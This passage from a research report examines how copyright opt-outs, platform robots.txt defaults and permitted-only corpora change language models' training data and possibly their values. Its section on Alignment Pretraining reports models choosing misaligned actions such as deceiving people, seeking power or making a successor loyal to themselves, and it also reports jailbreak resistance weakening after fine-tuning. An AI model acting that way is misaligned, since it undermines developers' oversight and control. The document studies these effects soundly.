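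The fivefold difference seems surprising because all five countries apply the same directive. To explain it, Lawenda compared the robots.txt files with the templates that website platforms and hosting companies generate for their customers. These companies' default settings had produced 15 to 78 per cent of the opt-outs, depending on the country.

Most of the Czech figure comes from Shoptet, a platform that runs online shops in the Czech Republic and Slovakia and refuses AI training by default. The refusal appeared in about 60 per cent of its Czech shops. In archived copies of 25 shops, 23 gained the line between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests a single software update. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84 per cent and Slovakia's from 2.94 to 0.88 per cent. The update seems to have more than quadrupled the Czech opt-out rate within weeks, with no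 change in the law.

Few site owners change a platform's default setting. The Polish shop platform IdoSell blocks AI crawlers by default, and 95 per cent of its shops had the block. Squarespace offers a similar block but leaves it off by default, and only 0.19 per cent of its live sites in the study used it.

Countries under the same directive therefore differ largely because their businesses use different web platforms. In Lawenda's statistical model, platforms account for 90 per cent of the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany and 84 per cent of the gap between Slovakia and Germany. National statutes might explain some of the rest. For example, Poland requires a machine-readable format with metadata, while Slovakia prescribes no form. Five countries are too few to separate the effect of such wording from other differences between them.

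The kind of site removed matters more for a model's values than the percentage of text removed. Shoptet's customers are shops, so most of the Czech text that its default removes probably describes products. Training on fewer Czech product descriptions is unlikely to change a model's advice about marriage. The same default on a popular blogging platform could have a larger effect, because it could remove thousands of personal accounts of family life, faith and politics in a language that has few of them online. Lawenda raises the possible loss of text in smaller languages but did not measure it.

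It is also unclear whether these defaults are legally valid. The directive requires the rightholder to reserve the use expressly, and a shop owner who has never opened the settings page has arguably reserved nothing. The owner may not even hold the copyright in the shop's text and photographs. If a court rejected such defaults, about three quarters of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs could lose legal effect. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice would probably still leave the pages out, since it has promised to obey robots.txt.

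Lawenda's lists undercount opt-outs because they are made from Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely appear there. To measure the gap, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes every registered name. In this sample 4.30 per cent of the reachable sites opted out, against 2.94 per cent on the Common Crawl list, which means the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. A researcher who compares Common Crawl's archive with and without the barred pages will underestimate the loss, because some of the barred pages were never in the archive.

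### Large sites and news sites

National averages count a corner shop's website the same as a national newspaper's, although the newspaper contributes far more text to a training corpus. Lawenda cites a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues of the websites behind three AI training corpora. They found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 domains that contributed the most tokens, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample. Those figures are now two years old, but Lawenda's own data still show a gap between large and small sites. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3 per cent had opted out, compared with 0.70 per cent for Germany as a whole.

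If the largest domains supplied half of a corpus, and the rates from the 2024 audit applied to its text (26.5 per cent for the largest domains and 3.4 per cent for the rest), about 15 per cent of the tokens would be off limits. But the share of sites off limits would be close to 3.4 per cent.

News publishers refuse AI crawlers most often. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that 48 per cent of the top news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. More recently, the IPTC found that 41.3 per cent of the publisher sites it checked blocked CCBot. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, a study by the Financial Times's consulting arm, FT Strategies, found that 57 of 70 large publishers fully blocked at least one AI crawler.

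News sites are a small part of the web but contain a large share of the professional reporting and commentary on questions people disagree about. An opt-out rule that removes 1 per cent of all sites could remove half the professional journalism, which would be more likely to affect a model's values than removing a random 1 per cent of sites.

### How opt-outs change the mix of news

If careful publishers opt out more often than careless ones, honouring opt-outs also changes the quality of the texts that remain. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for accuracy and political leaning. The study checked each site's robots.txt file for rules against 63 AI crawlers.

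In May 2025, 60.0 per cent of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The gap had widened quickly. In September 2023, only 23 per cent of the reputable sites had such a rule. Popularity does not fully explain the gap, because ten of the 14 working misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most popular sites barred no AI crawler from the whole site.

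Suppose a collection contains 90 reputable articles and 10 misinformation articles, and the developer honours every bar on using them. The developer keeps 40 per cent of the reputable articles and 90.9 per cent of the misinformation articles.

| | Reputable articles | Misinformation articles | Misinformation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opt-outs | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Every bar honoured | 36 | 9.09 | 20.2% |
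| Half the barred reputable articles licensed | 63 | 9.09 | 12.6% |

Honouring the bars doubles the share of misinformation, even though the number of misinformation articles falls slightly. The size of the shift depends on the starting mix, but the ratio of misinformation to reputable articles rises by a factor of 0.909 / 0.400, or about 2.3. A collection starting with 1 per cent misinformation would end up with 2.2 per cent.

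The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Every site publishes the same number of articles, so barring 60 per cent of sites removes 60 per cent of articles.
- The developer skips any site that bars any AI crawler, including crawlers that belong to other companies.
- Sites without a robots.txt file refuse as often as sites with one.
- Barred articles don't return through copies on other sites or through old archives.

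Some of these assumptions have little effect on the estimate. GPTBot was barred by 52.5 per cent of the reputable sites and 4.8 per cent of the misinformation sites. A developer that honoured only those bars would have 18.2 per cent misinformation, close to 20.2 per cent. Counting sites without a robots.txt file as open gives 19.7 per cent. The assumption of equal output could matter much more, because a large newspaper may publish hundreds of articles a day while a conspiracy site publishes three.

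Some sites also refuse crawlers at the server, whatever their robots.txt file allows. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting homepages under the names of two crawlers. They found that 24.8 per cent of the reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of the others refused ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. Because these rates are nearly equal, this blocking removes text but barely changes the mix of reputable and other sites. Requests under the name of the other crawler, Anthropic-AI, failed more often at reputable sites, so server blocking may still widen the gap between the two groups for some developers.

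Developers usually filter their data for quality, which could undo much of the effect. If a filter removed 80 per cent of misinformation articles and mistakenly removed 5 per cent of reputable ones, misinformation would make up 2.3 per cent of the filtered collection without opt-outs and 5.0 per cent if developers honoured every opt-out. Both figures are well below the original 10 per cent, but opt-outs still more than double the share because the filter starts with a higher proportion of misinformation.

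To cancel the effect completely, the developer would have to adjust specifically for the opt-outs. It could filter more strictly, or show the model each remaining reputable article about 2.3 times as often. Repeating articles would restore the proportions but not the variety, because 40 per cent of the reputable outlets would represent all of them, and the outlets that opt out may hold different views from those that don't.

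More misinformation in a corpus does not necessarily change a model's values. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training corpora or model behaviour. Media Bias/Fact Check mainly covers English-language outlets, so the study's rates may not apply to Czech or Hungarian news.

### Which texts come back under licence

Licensing half the barred reputable articles, as in the table, brings back 27 of them and reduces misinformation to 12.6 per cent. Assuming that half would be licensed may be optimistic. FT Strategies counted 30 AI or AI-search relationships in its data on publishers' commercial deals. If each belonged to a different one of the 57 publishers that fully block a crawler, about half of those publishers would have a deal. But one publisher may have several, so the share could be lower.

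Some deals may also cover only the articles that a chatbot fetches and shows to users, and such a deal can leave the training corpus unchanged. Publishers treat training and search differently. In the same study, 39 fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 16 fully blocked the crawler that OpenAI uses for search.

The first licensing deals that AI companies announced were with large news organisations. OpenAI's early partners included the Associated Press, Germany's Axel Springer, France's *Le Monde* and Spain's Prisa, which mostly supplied text in English, German, French and Spanish. A regional Slovak-language paper has a smaller archive to sell, and a developer may decide that a deal isn't worth the legal work. Licensing therefore probably restores text in the biggest languages first, and within each language it favours outlets that were already prominent.

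It also favours rich developers. A large American company can pay for texts that publishers have withheld, while a publicly funded European consortium may have to do without them. Levendowski described this inequality in 2018. The news missing from training data could therefore differ more between a rich and a poorer developer in one country than between two equally rich developers in different countries.

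### Whether crawlers comply

A bar removes text only if crawlers obey it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of compliance. Liu and colleagues found that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt, while Kim and colleagues found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because other programs were using the bots' names. Both findings can be true if the well-known companies mostly comply and the programs using their bots' names don't.

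Publishers restrict a company's crawler further when they think the company has broken the rules. In June 2024, reports accused the AI search company Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt. The following month, 26 reputable news sites that had given its crawler partial access barred it completely.

Abu-Fadel reported more recently that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties tracked by the firm ScalePost, and that only 0.15 per cent were for robots.txt files. A crawler needs to read this file only occasionally and can then fetch thousands of pages under the same rules, so the low share is consistent with regular checking. The 0.15 per cent comes to 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 a day for each property. That is more than enough to keep up with changes to the rules, though it doesn't prove that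 the crawlers obeyed them.

OpenAI no longer promises to follow robots.txt when it fetches a page at a user's request, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. This affects what ChatGPT can use in an answer, but OpenAI still lets sites refuse to have their pages used for training.

Indirect collection is the larger gap. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the new shared signal "window dressing" and pointed out that the four companies have not promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers or using collections such as Common Crawl. If a company trains on such text, a list of barred pages overstates what is missing from its training data. A European project that also checks opt-outs in the datasets it downloads could lose nearly everything on the list.

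## Checking models trained only on permitted text

One way to find out how a strict rule affects a model is to train the model twice, once with the restricted text and once without it. Researchers in Switzerland and Norway have done this. Other developers have trained models only on permitted text, with no second model for comparison, and their datasets show what fills the corpus when protected text is missing. Nearly all of this work measures the models' abilities, and very little of it measures their values.

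### With and without opted-out sites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of robots.txt by making a second version of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl, without the sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025. The second version had 8 per cent fewer tokens. It had a smaller share of news, science and technology and a larger share of personal blogs, but otherwise the mix hardly changed.

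The researchers then trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from each version. On ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 per cent and the model trained without opted-out text averaged 42.8 per cent, so leaving that text out did not visibly reduce performance.

To simulate every newspaper opting out, Fan and colleagues next removed 1,158 news publishers from the smaller version. This took away another 4 per cent of the tokens, yet the average score was 42.6 per cent. Scores did not drop even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, so for facts at least, the model loses less than one would expect from the list of barred sites. Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites republish the news. In the full collection, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a run of 50 words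 or tokens with a *New York Times* article, compared with 0.267 per cent without the opted-out sites.

Excluding opted-out text did weaken performance in a few areas, including medicine. The model trained without this text was worse at rejecting false claims written to mislead it and at recalling facts from tables and lists. When Fan and colleagues gave a longer-trained model extra training that included the barred medical sites, it scored 63.0 per cent on questions from biomedical research, compared with 61.4 per cent after the same extra training without them. Restoring the barred news sites made little difference, but this may be partly because they held only about 1 billion tokens, compared with about 10 billion for the medical sites.

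These results are weak evidence about opinions. Both versions came from a collection already filtered for educational content, which probably contained few newspaper columns. The tests are also noisy for models this small. On one of them, the model trained on less text scored 5.3 points higher for no obvious reason.

### With and without protected Norwegian books and newspapers

In late 2023 Norwegian publishers demanded compensation if developers used their works for training. The culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what those works add to a language model. The library and two universities trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

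The team's base corpus had 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, official reports, code, out-of-copyright books and some newspapers. An extended corpus of 82 billion words added copyrighted books and newspapers, with the publishers' consent. The team trained one model on each corpus for the same number of steps, then tested both on 28 tasks, from translation to common-sense reasoning. The model trained on the extended corpus had a total score 6.73 per cent higher.

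The team also gave the base model extra training on particular kinds of protected text:

| Text added | Change in total score |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Both comparisons are imperfect. The models in the table had more training than the base model, which may account for some of the gains. Only about 27 billion of the 42 billion words added in the extended corpus were protected. The rest were mostly web pages, Wikipedia and code, partly because the team kept the balance between languages constant.

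The result for fiction depends heavily on what the tests measure. The fiction model wrote the most varied text, but none of the tasks involved telling a story or following a plot. A model could learn a good deal about loyalty or shame from novels without getting better at summarising a news report.

Newspapers improved the Norwegian models but made no meaningful difference in the Swiss experiment, which used English. English news has many copies and paraphrases elsewhere on the web, and Norwegian news presumably has fewer. The Norwegian tests also give higher scores for good Norwegian, the skill that newspapers improved most. A strict rule may therefore reduce model quality more in a small language than in English.

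Much of the advantage disappeared when the team changed how it trained the models. When training started from the finished weights of Mistral 7B, a model trained mainly on English, the gap between the base and extended versions was only 0.6 per cent. This suggests that a developer that builds on another company's weights may get much of what its own corpus lacks. For the models trained from scratch, post-training on almost 5,000 example instructions reduced the gap from 6.7 to 2.9 per cent.

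One of the nine skills, "Fairness & Truthfulness", is close to a measure of values. It combines a test for bias about race, religion, gender and similar traits with a test of common misconceptions. Protected text lowered this score from 53.5 to 51.0 in the models trained from scratch but raised it from 51.3 to 54.6 in those that started from Mistral. The combined score would not show whether a model had become both more truthful and more biased.

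### Four projects that use only permitted text

Projects that train only on permitted text follow different rules. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Swiss models that follow an opt-out rule much like the EU's. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset limited to text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, and two models trained on it, called Comma. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach in many languages. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) documents the open part of the data for GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch model.

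| Project | Data rule | Main sources | Languages | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | No sites that had opted out by January 2025 | Web pages, Wikipedia, open code | 1,811; about 40% of the data is not English | Close to similar-sized models on language tests |
| Comma | Public domain or open licence | Science, government, court rulings, patents, wikis, books before 1929 | English | Good at academic knowledge and code, weaker at everyday common sense |
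| Common Corpus | Public domain or open licence | Official and financial documents, science, code, old books and periodicals | Nine with at least 10 billion tokens each, and many smaller ones | Good at grammar, weaker at stories and everyday causes |
| GPT-NL | Public domain or the loosest open licences, plus paid or agreed licences | Council papers, laws, court rulings, archives, licensed news | Mainly Dutch and English | No test results in the corpus paper |

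Apertus is the most conventional of these models because it still learns mostly from the web. Its developers checked the robots.txt files of up to two million of the sites that supplied the most text. They removed blocked pages from crawls going back to 2013, so if a newspaper opted out in 2024, its 2015 articles were removed too. This filtered out about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the rest. The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 per cent on general language tests, compared with 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size and 69.8 for a slightly larger Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

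The developers also removed the 5 per cent of documents most likely to be toxic in each of nine languages. This cut was about as large as the one made for opt-outs, and it targeted text about race, religion, gender and sexuality. If Apertus had unusual views on those subjects, the toxicity filter would be a more obvious explanation than copyright.

The drawbacks of a stricter rule are clearer with Comma. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on several datasets. The model trained on their dataset, the Common Pile, beat those trained on other openly licensed datasets on every test. It also beat the model trained on ordinary web text on academic knowledge, but did much worse on everyday common sense. They point out that one of the common-sense tests depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport, which are scarce in the Common Pile. People also use blogs and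 similar sources to write about how they live, so the model may have seen fewer ordinary opinions about family, money and manners.

The models trained on Common Corpus are small, which limits what their scores can show. The larger one scored 79.7 per cent on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as Google's similar-sized Gemma 3. It scored 52.6 per cent on choosing the right ending for a short story, compared with 59.4 for Gemma 3 and 50 for guessing.

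GPT-NL has the narrowest rule. Its developers leave out Wikipedia, whose licence requires people to share adaptations on the same terms, because they worry that a model might count as an adaptation. Instead they turn entries from Wikidata, a database of facts, into sentences such as "Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange". A model can learn facts from these sentences, but not the arguments that a Wikipedia article on abortion would describe.

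Official documents make up more than 60 per cent of the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens in the open corpus. They include 14.1 billion tokens of municipal council papers, along with laws, government documents, parliamentary papers and court rulings. The open web contributed only 37 million words after a strict licence check. The developers supplemented the open corpus with about 25 billion licensed Dutch tokens from news publishers and other partners.

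The developers also disagree about which sources are safe. Kandpal and colleagues accept Wikipedia but reject OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts, because they do not trust the licence labels. Van Oort and colleagues accept OpenAlex and YouTube Commons but reject Wikipedia.

### How copyright favours older books

A developer can use recent text freely only if the law leaves it unprotected, as with American federal documents, or its owner has released it. Most commercial books and journalism since the mid-twentieth century meet neither condition. A corpus limited to permitted text therefore tends to combine old books with recent official and scientific documents, with a gap in between. It could include court decisions and parliamentary debates about the women's movement of the 1970s, but few of the books that the movement's members wrote.

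Permitted text can be very old. About three-quarters of the English tokens in GPT-NL's open corpus come from public-domain collections, largely old books and newspapers. Van Oort and colleagues note that the Dutch text in Common Corpus is mostly about 140 years old. In their own Dutch data, archives and out-of-copyright texts make up only about 11 per cent. Adding the licensed tokens lowers that share to about 7 per cent, before any choice to show the model some sources more often than others. A developer that can't get such licences has to accept more old text or train on less text.

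Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that many of their historical texts fall short of modern ethical standards and would teach a model harmful language. They built a classifier to filter such text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that ordinary filters, which were trained on web pages, perform badly on historical writing.

Even a good toxicity filter will miss some dated values because they aren't expressed in abusive language. An 1890 household manual, for example, might politely assume that a wife will obey her husband. Removing every book with such assumptions would remove much of the period's writing, so a developer would probably have to rely on modern text and post-training to outweigh those assumptions.

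### Models trained only on historical text

Some researchers exclude modern text on purpose. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of pre-1913 text. A historical language model project at the universities of Zurich and Cologne also has models whose training text stops at that date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes the larger Talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Talkie's sources are books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases, much like those in permitted-only corpora. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the approach to Classical Chinese.

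These models are an extreme case of Levendowski's example of an assistant that knew only old meanings of "queer". Training text that ends in 1913 contains nothing about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and most of its political writing comes from countries where women could not vote. A model trained on it would probably answer questions about marriage or empire differently from a modern model. TypewriterLM's developers tested its language understanding and its knowledge of 2,344 historical events, including whether it knew about anything after its cutoff. Those tests show that its knowledge is dated, but they don't measure its values.

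Post-training also makes the comparison with a commercial model less direct. TypewriterLM's developers limited its post-training answers to words found in historical documents, to keep out modern language. The developer of an assistant built only on permitted text would instead train it on modern examples of good behaviour.

Making a modern model sound old is harder. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that asking leading models to write like people of an earlier time was not enough to produce convincing text. Further training on about 200 passages from the period, which cost $29.50, brought the style much closer, although human readers could still tell the difference. However, style is a poor guide to whether a model's moral judgements have changed.

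### What capability scores can say about values

Fan and colleagues measured knowledge, reasoning and memorised text. The tests of Comma and the Common Corpus models also measured capability. The Norwegian team's bias test came closest to measuring values, but it did not cover disputed moral or political questions in general.

The Swiss team addressed values directly in post-training. For controversial topics, it wrote the Swiss AI Charter, a set of 11 principles that draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. It surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and 97.3 per cent of the responses that took a side agreed with the principles. A Qwen model then rated possible answers by how well they followed the Charter, and the team trained Apertus to prefer the higher-rated ones.

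The survey measured residents' values, not the model's. Many of the principles, such as giving accurate answers and preventing harm, would probably be popular in other countries too. There is no otherwise identical version of Apertus trained with the opted-out sites included, so we can't tell from its behaviour what the opt-outs changed. If Apertus has Swiss values, the Charter is a more likely source than the missing 8 per cent of English text.

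Capability tests use questions with known answers, so their scores don't measure how a model responds to contested questions. Models with equal scores may have different values, and a lower score in medicine doesn't show that a model's values differ.

The scores show whether information remains after sources are removed from the training data. If a model can still answer questions about the news without having trained on newspapers, other sites must carry much of the same material, and they may also carry the common opinions about it. Less common opinions are more likely to be lost, because a column by a rural priest may appear on only one site, while many sites repeat a report that a government has fallen.

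A small change in the corpus could also affect a model's answer to a contested question without affecting its test score. Suppose the missing text lowers the probability of one answer by 0.04. If the model gave the correct answer to a factual question a probability of 0.90, it still answers correctly at 0.86. But on a moral question where the model was almost evenly split between two answers, a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 changes which one is more likely. Such a narrow reversal might disappear if someone reworded the question, and then it would not count as a difference in values.

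A direct test would be to give both models in a matched pair the same post-training and ask them the same contested questions in several wordings. Fan and colleagues' pair has the right design, but the models may be too small to give consistent answers. Both scored 32 per cent on a broad test of academic knowledge where guessing would score 25 per cent.

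## Judging how far training text sets a model's values

Several research teams have changed a model's pretraining text and then asked it questions about politics, China's government, or how an AI should behave when its own interests are at stake. None of them removed text for copyright reasons, but their results give some idea of how much text has to change to shift a model's answers, and how much of that shift remains after post-training.

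### How prediction produces a leaning

Suppose a corpus contains many passages that ask whether a country should admit more refugees, and 60 per cent of them go on to answer yes. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "yes". Its average score on these passages, under the pretraining objective, is

0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p)

This is largest when p = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the corpus. Sampled answers will then be yes about 60 per cent of the time, although nobody chose that figure.

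Real models also learn which kinds of writer hold which views. Given the first lines of a party manifesto, a good model continues with that party's views, regardless of which views are most common in the corpus. A model shows a general leaning when the prompt gives few clues about who is speaking, or when it names a speaker often described in the corpus, such as "an AI assistant".

Researchers call a model that has not had post-training a base model. Post-training can strengthen a leaning by rewarding answers the base model already tended to give, or replace it by teaching the opposite. It can also hide the leaning, so that it rarely shows in the model's answers until an unusual prompt or further training brings it out.

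### An illustration with log-odds

The log-odds of an answer with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50 per cent. Adding a fixed amount to them moves the probability a lot near 50 per cent and very little near 0 or 100. As a deliberate simplification, suppose that

log-odds in the finished model = log-odds in the corpus + s

where s is a shift that post-training adds. Now suppose a legal rule lowers one view's share of the relevant text from 60 to 55 per cent. The table compares a model trained without the rule and one trained under it.

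| Post-training shift (s) | Without the rule | Under the rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 80.3% | 76.9% | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 96.8% | 96.1% | 0.7 points |
| −3 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 1.2 points |

If post-training doesn't affect answers to the question, users see the whole five-point difference. If it shifts the log-odds by 3 in either direction, almost nobody would notice the difference. The gap in log-odds is 0.2 in every row, however, so in this illustration post-training only hides the difference. A prompt that cancelled the shift would bring the five points back.

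Differences in the corpus should therefore persist mainly on questions that post-training does not address. The one exception is a weak push against the majority view (s = −0.3), which leaves the models at 52.6 and 47.5 per cent, still about five points apart but now on opposite sides of 50 per cent.

The illustration leaves out a third response that many assistants readily give, which is declining to take a side. It also assumes that post-training shifts both models by the same amount, which experiments can check.

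### Training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues started with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two language models from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion weights. They continued pretraining copies of each model on six collections of similar size. Three contained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites, and the other three contained the same categories of text from the discussion site Reddit. They then scored the models on the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to place a respondent between −10 and 10 on a social axis and an economic one.

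The models mostly shifted toward the political leaning of their new training text. The most striking shift was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97, on the conservative side of the social axis, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most other shifts were small. Feng and colleagues also tried to produce an extreme model by adding more partisan text and repeating it more often, but the scores stayed well away from the ends of the scale.

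Each model in this experiment read only one side's text during the extra training, a far larger change than any copyright rule would make. The models also had no chat-style post-training, so the experiment supports only the first half of the argument, that text can change a base model's political answers.

Feng and colleagues also found that BERT and its relatives, including RoBERTa, were more socially conservative than the GPT models, and suggested that books in the early training data might explain the difference. Corpora limited to permitted text often rely on old books, but this finding is poor evidence that old books would make a model more conservative, because the collection in question, BookCorpus, consists largely of recent self-published novels.

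### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the closest experiment so far to removing text from a modern corpus. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace it. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

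The test put each model in a scenario and offered it two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues call the second choice misaligned, along with choices such as deceiving people or seeking power.

All four models then went through the same post-training. They first learned to imitate example answers from 2.15 million conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then learned to favour the better answer in each of 270,000 pairs (preference optimisation). The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

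| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Removing AI discussion made a 14-point difference in the base models and a 4-point difference after post-training. The 4-point difference grew to almost 10 points when the instructions began with "You are an AI assistant", so post-training had partly hidden the effect.

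These figures don't fit the log-odds illustration very well. Post-training lowered the ordinary model's log-odds by 0.41. The same shift would have taken the filtered model from 31 per cent to 23, but it stayed at 31. Post-training therefore removed more of the difference between the models than a constant shift would have.

The model trained on text about bad AI behaviour fits a constant shift even less well. It began as the most misaligned of the four and ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model, whereas a constant shift would have kept them in the same order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If that is right, nobody can safely predict even the direction in which a finished model will differ from knowing what text it lacks.

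The timing of the text mattered too. When the researchers added the documents about bad behaviour only in the last 1 per cent of base training, the base model chose the misaligned action 73.5 per cent of the time. After post-training it still did so 45.7 per cent of the time, well above the ordinary model's rate. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also reports that the final stretch of pretraining text affects what later training does to a model. Developers often save their best-edited text for this stretch. If an opt-out removes a newspaper from it, the effect could be larger than the newspaper's share of all tokens suggests.

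The experiment has some weaknesses. Tice and colleagues wrote the synthetic documents about the same scenarios as the test questions, although the good examples also helped on 1,503 questions with no matching documents. Training each base model took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so they trained each version only once and can't say how much the results would vary by chance. They also left out some methods that leading companies now use, such as training a model against a written list of principles.

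The post-training data partly explains why the effect of pretraining persisted. Its safety examples were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests from users, and hardly any were about an AI that deceives its developers. Post-training barely covered what the test measured, and much of the pretraining effect survived, as the illustration predicts. On tests of personality traits such as narcissism, the same post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

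*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) examined what happens to a model's values when someone trains the finished model further for another purpose. The researchers built desired values into some models from the first token of pretraining, then trained all their models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model's scores on values fell, but the models trained on those values from the start kept their lead. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, was less durable. The success rate of one type of attack rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early training gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent.

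A company that adapts another developer's finished model could therefore unintentionally weaken what the model learned in post-training. Some differences that started in pretraining might then become visible again.

### State media in Chinese training data

Few voters have settled opinions on AI behaviour, the subject of the experiments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an openly political subject in *State media control influences large language models*. They compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long strings of words with that news. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

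To test how state-scripted news affects a model, researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on up to 64,000 such articles. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary English instructions and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the articles had no effect.

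At 1,000 tokens each, 6,400 articles would equal 0.0003 per cent of the 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's original pretraining. So a tiny amount of text can change a model's political answers, and English post-training doesn't necessarily undo the change.

Other small changes to training text may not have the same effect. Llama 2's training data contained very little Chinese, so the articles made up a larger share of the Chinese text. They also came at the end of pretraining, when text has more influence, as Waight and colleagues point out. Other Chinese text moved the answers in the same direction, though less, so training on more Chinese of any kind accounts for some of the effect. The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. Some answers did change completely. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered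 yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared the answers of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to the same questions in Chinese and English. On average, 75 per cent of the raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China. OpenAI's post-training had not removed the difference. State control may not fully explain it, however, because Chinese and English texts differ in many other ways.

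Waight and colleagues also point out that independent publishers increasingly restrict access to their work, while state-owned outlets often leave theirs open because they don't depend on subscriptions. If 24 per cent of the documents about a leader come from state-coordinated news, and opt-outs remove 40 per cent of the rest, the state's share rises to 34 per cent even though the state has published nothing new. This is a change of 0.51 in log-odds, two and a half times the change in the illustration.

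Opting out would be much less effective at removing the state's own articles, because other sites had copied their wording. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

### How post-training sets stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion weights during post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. Another model classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

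Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. The smallest Llama model became 38 points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration when the researchers fine-tuned it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It reached roughly that level within the first 9 per cent of training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed its neutrality but made it 15 points more supportive. The datasets differ in the same way, since about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive.

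Nobody made either dataset to teach a view on immigration. A developer can therefore believe that its post-training doesn't cover a subject when the example conversations are full of opinions about it. Only the content of the examples matters for the log-odds illustration, and there may be fewer subjects that post-training doesn't cover than developers think.

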